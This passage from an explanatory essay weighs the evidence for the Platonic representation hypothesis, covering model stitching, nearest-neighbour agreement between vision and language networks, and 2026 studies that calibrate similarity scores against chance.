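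P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur within a short time of each other. Images and descriptions correspond one to one, so these probabilities are the same for both. An image network and a text network therefore end up with the same inner products, apart from the constant.

Successful stitching with an affine map can't establish that two networks' representations share the same geometry, because an affine map can stretch some directions and shrink others, which changes the inner products. In the worked example with three classes, the stitch turned a right-angled triangle of class centres into an equilateral one and still gave the right answers.

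Huh and colleagues discuss stitching in the paper only as part of a survey of earlier work, citing the scenes-to-objects result, the stitches between supervised and self-supervised networks, and the linear map from images into GPT-J. They also cite a method by Moschella and colleagues that needs no trained stitch. The method describes each input by its similarity to a fixed set of reference inputs, which lets an encoder trained on English work with a decoder trained on French. This is better evidence of shared geometry, because there is no trained connector that could map clusters to answers, and the method works only if the similarities carry over from one network to the other.

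Their own experiments compare nearest neighbours. For each input, they find the k inputs whose activations are most similar in each network and compute

mutual nearest-neighbour score = number of neighbours in common / k

The score is then averaged over all inputs. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on more tasks had more neighbours in common. To compare vision and language networks, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and set k to 10. Better language models agreed more with vision networks, but the score reached only 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten. Chance would give about 0.01. They leave open whether 0.16 means strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain.

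Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the hypothesis relies mainly on geometric comparisons. Those measurements would be unaffected if stitching turned out to be worthless as evidence, though part of the survey would lose its force. They don't think the hypothesis explains their own stitches, since it is hard to see what photographs, birdsong and random clusters would have in common, but they accept that networks that do converge on shared representations might stitch well.

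Their networks are not counterexamples to the hypothesis either, because Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems that perform well on many tasks and say that narrow ones may rely on shortcuts "detached from reality". A network that names ten colours is very narrow. But this limit also makes stitching weaker evidence for the hypothesis, because stitching succeeds even between networks that the hypothesis does not predict will converge.

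### Geometric tests since 2025

The geometric evidence also has problems. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some similarity scores rise with network size even when the activations are unrelated. With n inputs and d activations per layer, CKA's chance level grows roughly in proportion to d/n, so wider networks look more alike. Deeper networks do too, because researchers usually report the best score over all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from.

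Their correction shuffles the pairing between images and captions many times and recomputes the score, including the search for the best pair of layers. They take a threshold τ that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed and rescale the observed score s:

calibrated score = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on which inputs are close to each other but not on the distances between them, and say this "refines rather than refutes" the hypothesis.

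Stitching needs a chance level too, but shuffling individual labels would set it too low, because the stitch would have nothing to learn and almost any real result would look impressive. Gröger and colleagues note that when samples come in groups, a valid shuffle has to preserve the grouping. For a classifier, that suggests shuffling whole classes, as Smith and colleagues did when they shifted the digit labels. The late layers generally reached the baseline even with the shifted labels, so correcting for this chance level would remove most of the success at those layers. It would remove less at the early layers of the grey-digit network, where the shifted labels always lowered accuracy somewhat.

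In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) question the nearest-neighbour result. Among only 1,024 inputs, an item's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it, and two networks can agree simply because no closer match is available. Among millions of inputs, the nearest neighbour of a car may be a photograph of a car in the same pose for a vision network, but a caption about the same model of car for a language model.

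When measured using each input's ten nearest neighbours, agreement between DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 inputs to 0.008 among 15 million. Pairs of networks with the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so collection size alone can't explain the fall. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, agreement between image and text stayed stable. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language networks share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. Longer captions increased agreement, but only up to about 100 to 250 words.

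They also tested 55 language models and found that recent ones no longer follow the original trend on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) attribute much of this to poor captions. With detailed captions written by people, the correlation between a language model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and its agreement with a vision network was 0.66 across 21 models. It was still 0.59 after they shortened those captions to a tenth of their length, but 0.46 with the short, noisy Wikipedia captions.

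This restores the trend, but it doesn't answer the objection about fine detail, since Herbst and colleagues also looked for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs. Even there, vision and language networks scored a little above 0.3 at best, against about 0.5 for two networks of the same modality. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) reports that language models differ in how consistently they represent different captions of the same scene, and that correcting for this changes both the ranking of models and the interpretation of trends with scale.

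Researchers still disagree widely about the hypothesis. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", while *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the measured alignment may come from spurious correlations. There is strong evidence that representations match at the level of categories, but much weaker evidence that they match in detail. A stitching task with ten or even a thousand classes mainly tests the category level, so more such results would do little to settle the disagreement.

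Li and colleagues used stitching as direct evidence for the hypothesis in their recent world-model experiments. They used it alongside a nearest-neighbour measure because similar geometry doesn't guarantee that one network can use another's activations. On the nearest-neighbour measure, predictors with transformer encoders became more alike during training, while one with a ResNet encoder stayed different. But Li and colleagues left the ResNet predictor out of the stitching experiments because its features have the wrong format. They therefore didn't test stitching on the pair with the least similar geometry, and the main results include no other pair that ought to fail.

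### Does changing the task matter?

The experiments with birdsong, colour patches and random clusters refute the general claim that only similar representations can be stitched. However, the most striking successes came from changing the stitching task, so they don't show how often unrelated networks would stitch in the original setting. The experiments also don't show that any particular pair of CIFAR-10 networks has dissimilar representations.

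However, Smith and colleagues also compared colour and shape networks on one common task, coloured digits, and stitching again succeeded at every layer. A defender of stitching can still say that the colour network passed on information about shape, but would then have to give up the claim that stitching shows what a network uses. It is also unclear how typical the coloured digits are, since photographs rarely contain two cues that predict the label perfectly, though they often contain cues that nearly always occur together.

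Athanasiadis and colleagues agree that a high score for such networks is misleading, but they attribute the problem to the ordinary test covering only the path from the activations forward to the output. Their invariance-aware version therefore keeps stitching but changes the training inputs. Smith and colleagues are more pessimistic and think the functional approach is insufficient on its own. They also want measures of what information a network encodes and how it arranges that information.

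Geometric measures can also miss differences in the features that networks use. Smith and colleagues cite work by Dujmović and colleagues, who built artificial datasets to show this for representational similarity analysis, which compares the distances between inputs in two networks.

### Early layers and failed stitches

Another reply is that clusters explain success at late layers, but the original claims also covered early ones. The results for large networks partly support this, because random clusters stitched badly into the ImageNet receiver at the earliest cuts, as did photographs into the birdsong network. If unrelated networks nearly always fail at such cuts (as in the second row of the table of invented figures), a successful stitch between two ImageNet networks at those cuts would be strong evidence that they share something.

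The reply fails for small networks, since the colour-patch network stitched perfectly into the digit-reading network even at the first stitching point. Bansal and colleagues got their results for networks trained from different starting weights on CIFAR-10, which is harder than naming colours but much easier than ImageNet. Nobody has established how often unrelated networks can be stitched successfully at that scale.

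Failed stitches can make networks look less similar than they are. A stitch may fail because no suitable map exists or because training didn't find one, and accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two. For the satellite images, a better training recipe roughly doubled the accuracy at an early cut. The stricter test has the same ambiguity, because Athanasiadis and colleagues assume that ordinary training finds a unique best stitch, and therefore that any lower score on the generated inputs reflects a real difference between the networks.

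Smith and colleagues' claim that "no meaningful conclusion can be drawn" from whether two networks stitch is too strong as a general statement. It would be true if stitching succeeded equally often with and without shared information, as it did in their coloured-digit experiments. But the success rates of unrelated networks vary widely with network size, the depth of the cut and the difficulty of the task.

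Stitches between unrelated networks scored low at early cuts, but they were trained only briefly and without tuning. If longer training would have made them work, stitching succeeds without shared information more often than these scores suggest, and early successes between related networks are weaker evidence of shared representations. A fair estimate would require training the stitches equally thoroughly for related and unrelated pairs.
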